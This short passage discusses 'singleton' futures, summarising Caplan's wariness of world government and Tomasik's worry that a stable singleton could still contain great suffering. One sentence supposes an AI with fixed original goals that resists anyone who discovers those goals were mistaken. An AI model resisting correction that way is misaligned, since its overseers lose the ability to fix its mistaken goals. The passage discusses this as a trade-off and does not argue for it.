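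Most mechanisms that would make a good singleton last would also protect a bad one. Total surveillance would stop a terrorist group and a democratic opposition equally well. An AI whose original goals were fixed would resist corruption, but it would also resist anyone who discovered that those goals were mistaken. For this reason, Caplan is wary of world government even as a response to other catastrophes. In the extracts on Econlib, he argues that people who turn to it for protection could help bring about something worse.

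A stable singleton with no cruel intentions might still contain a great deal of suffering. Tomasik blames Darwinian competition for the suffering so far, but he doesn't expect suffering to stop if competition does. Future people might run detailed simulations of evolution, including the pain it involves. They might also create minds that learn from something like pain, because negative experiences seem to help minds learn quickly. He is still somewhat more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, since it would waste fewer resources on conflict and might put less pressure on minds to learn as fast as possible.
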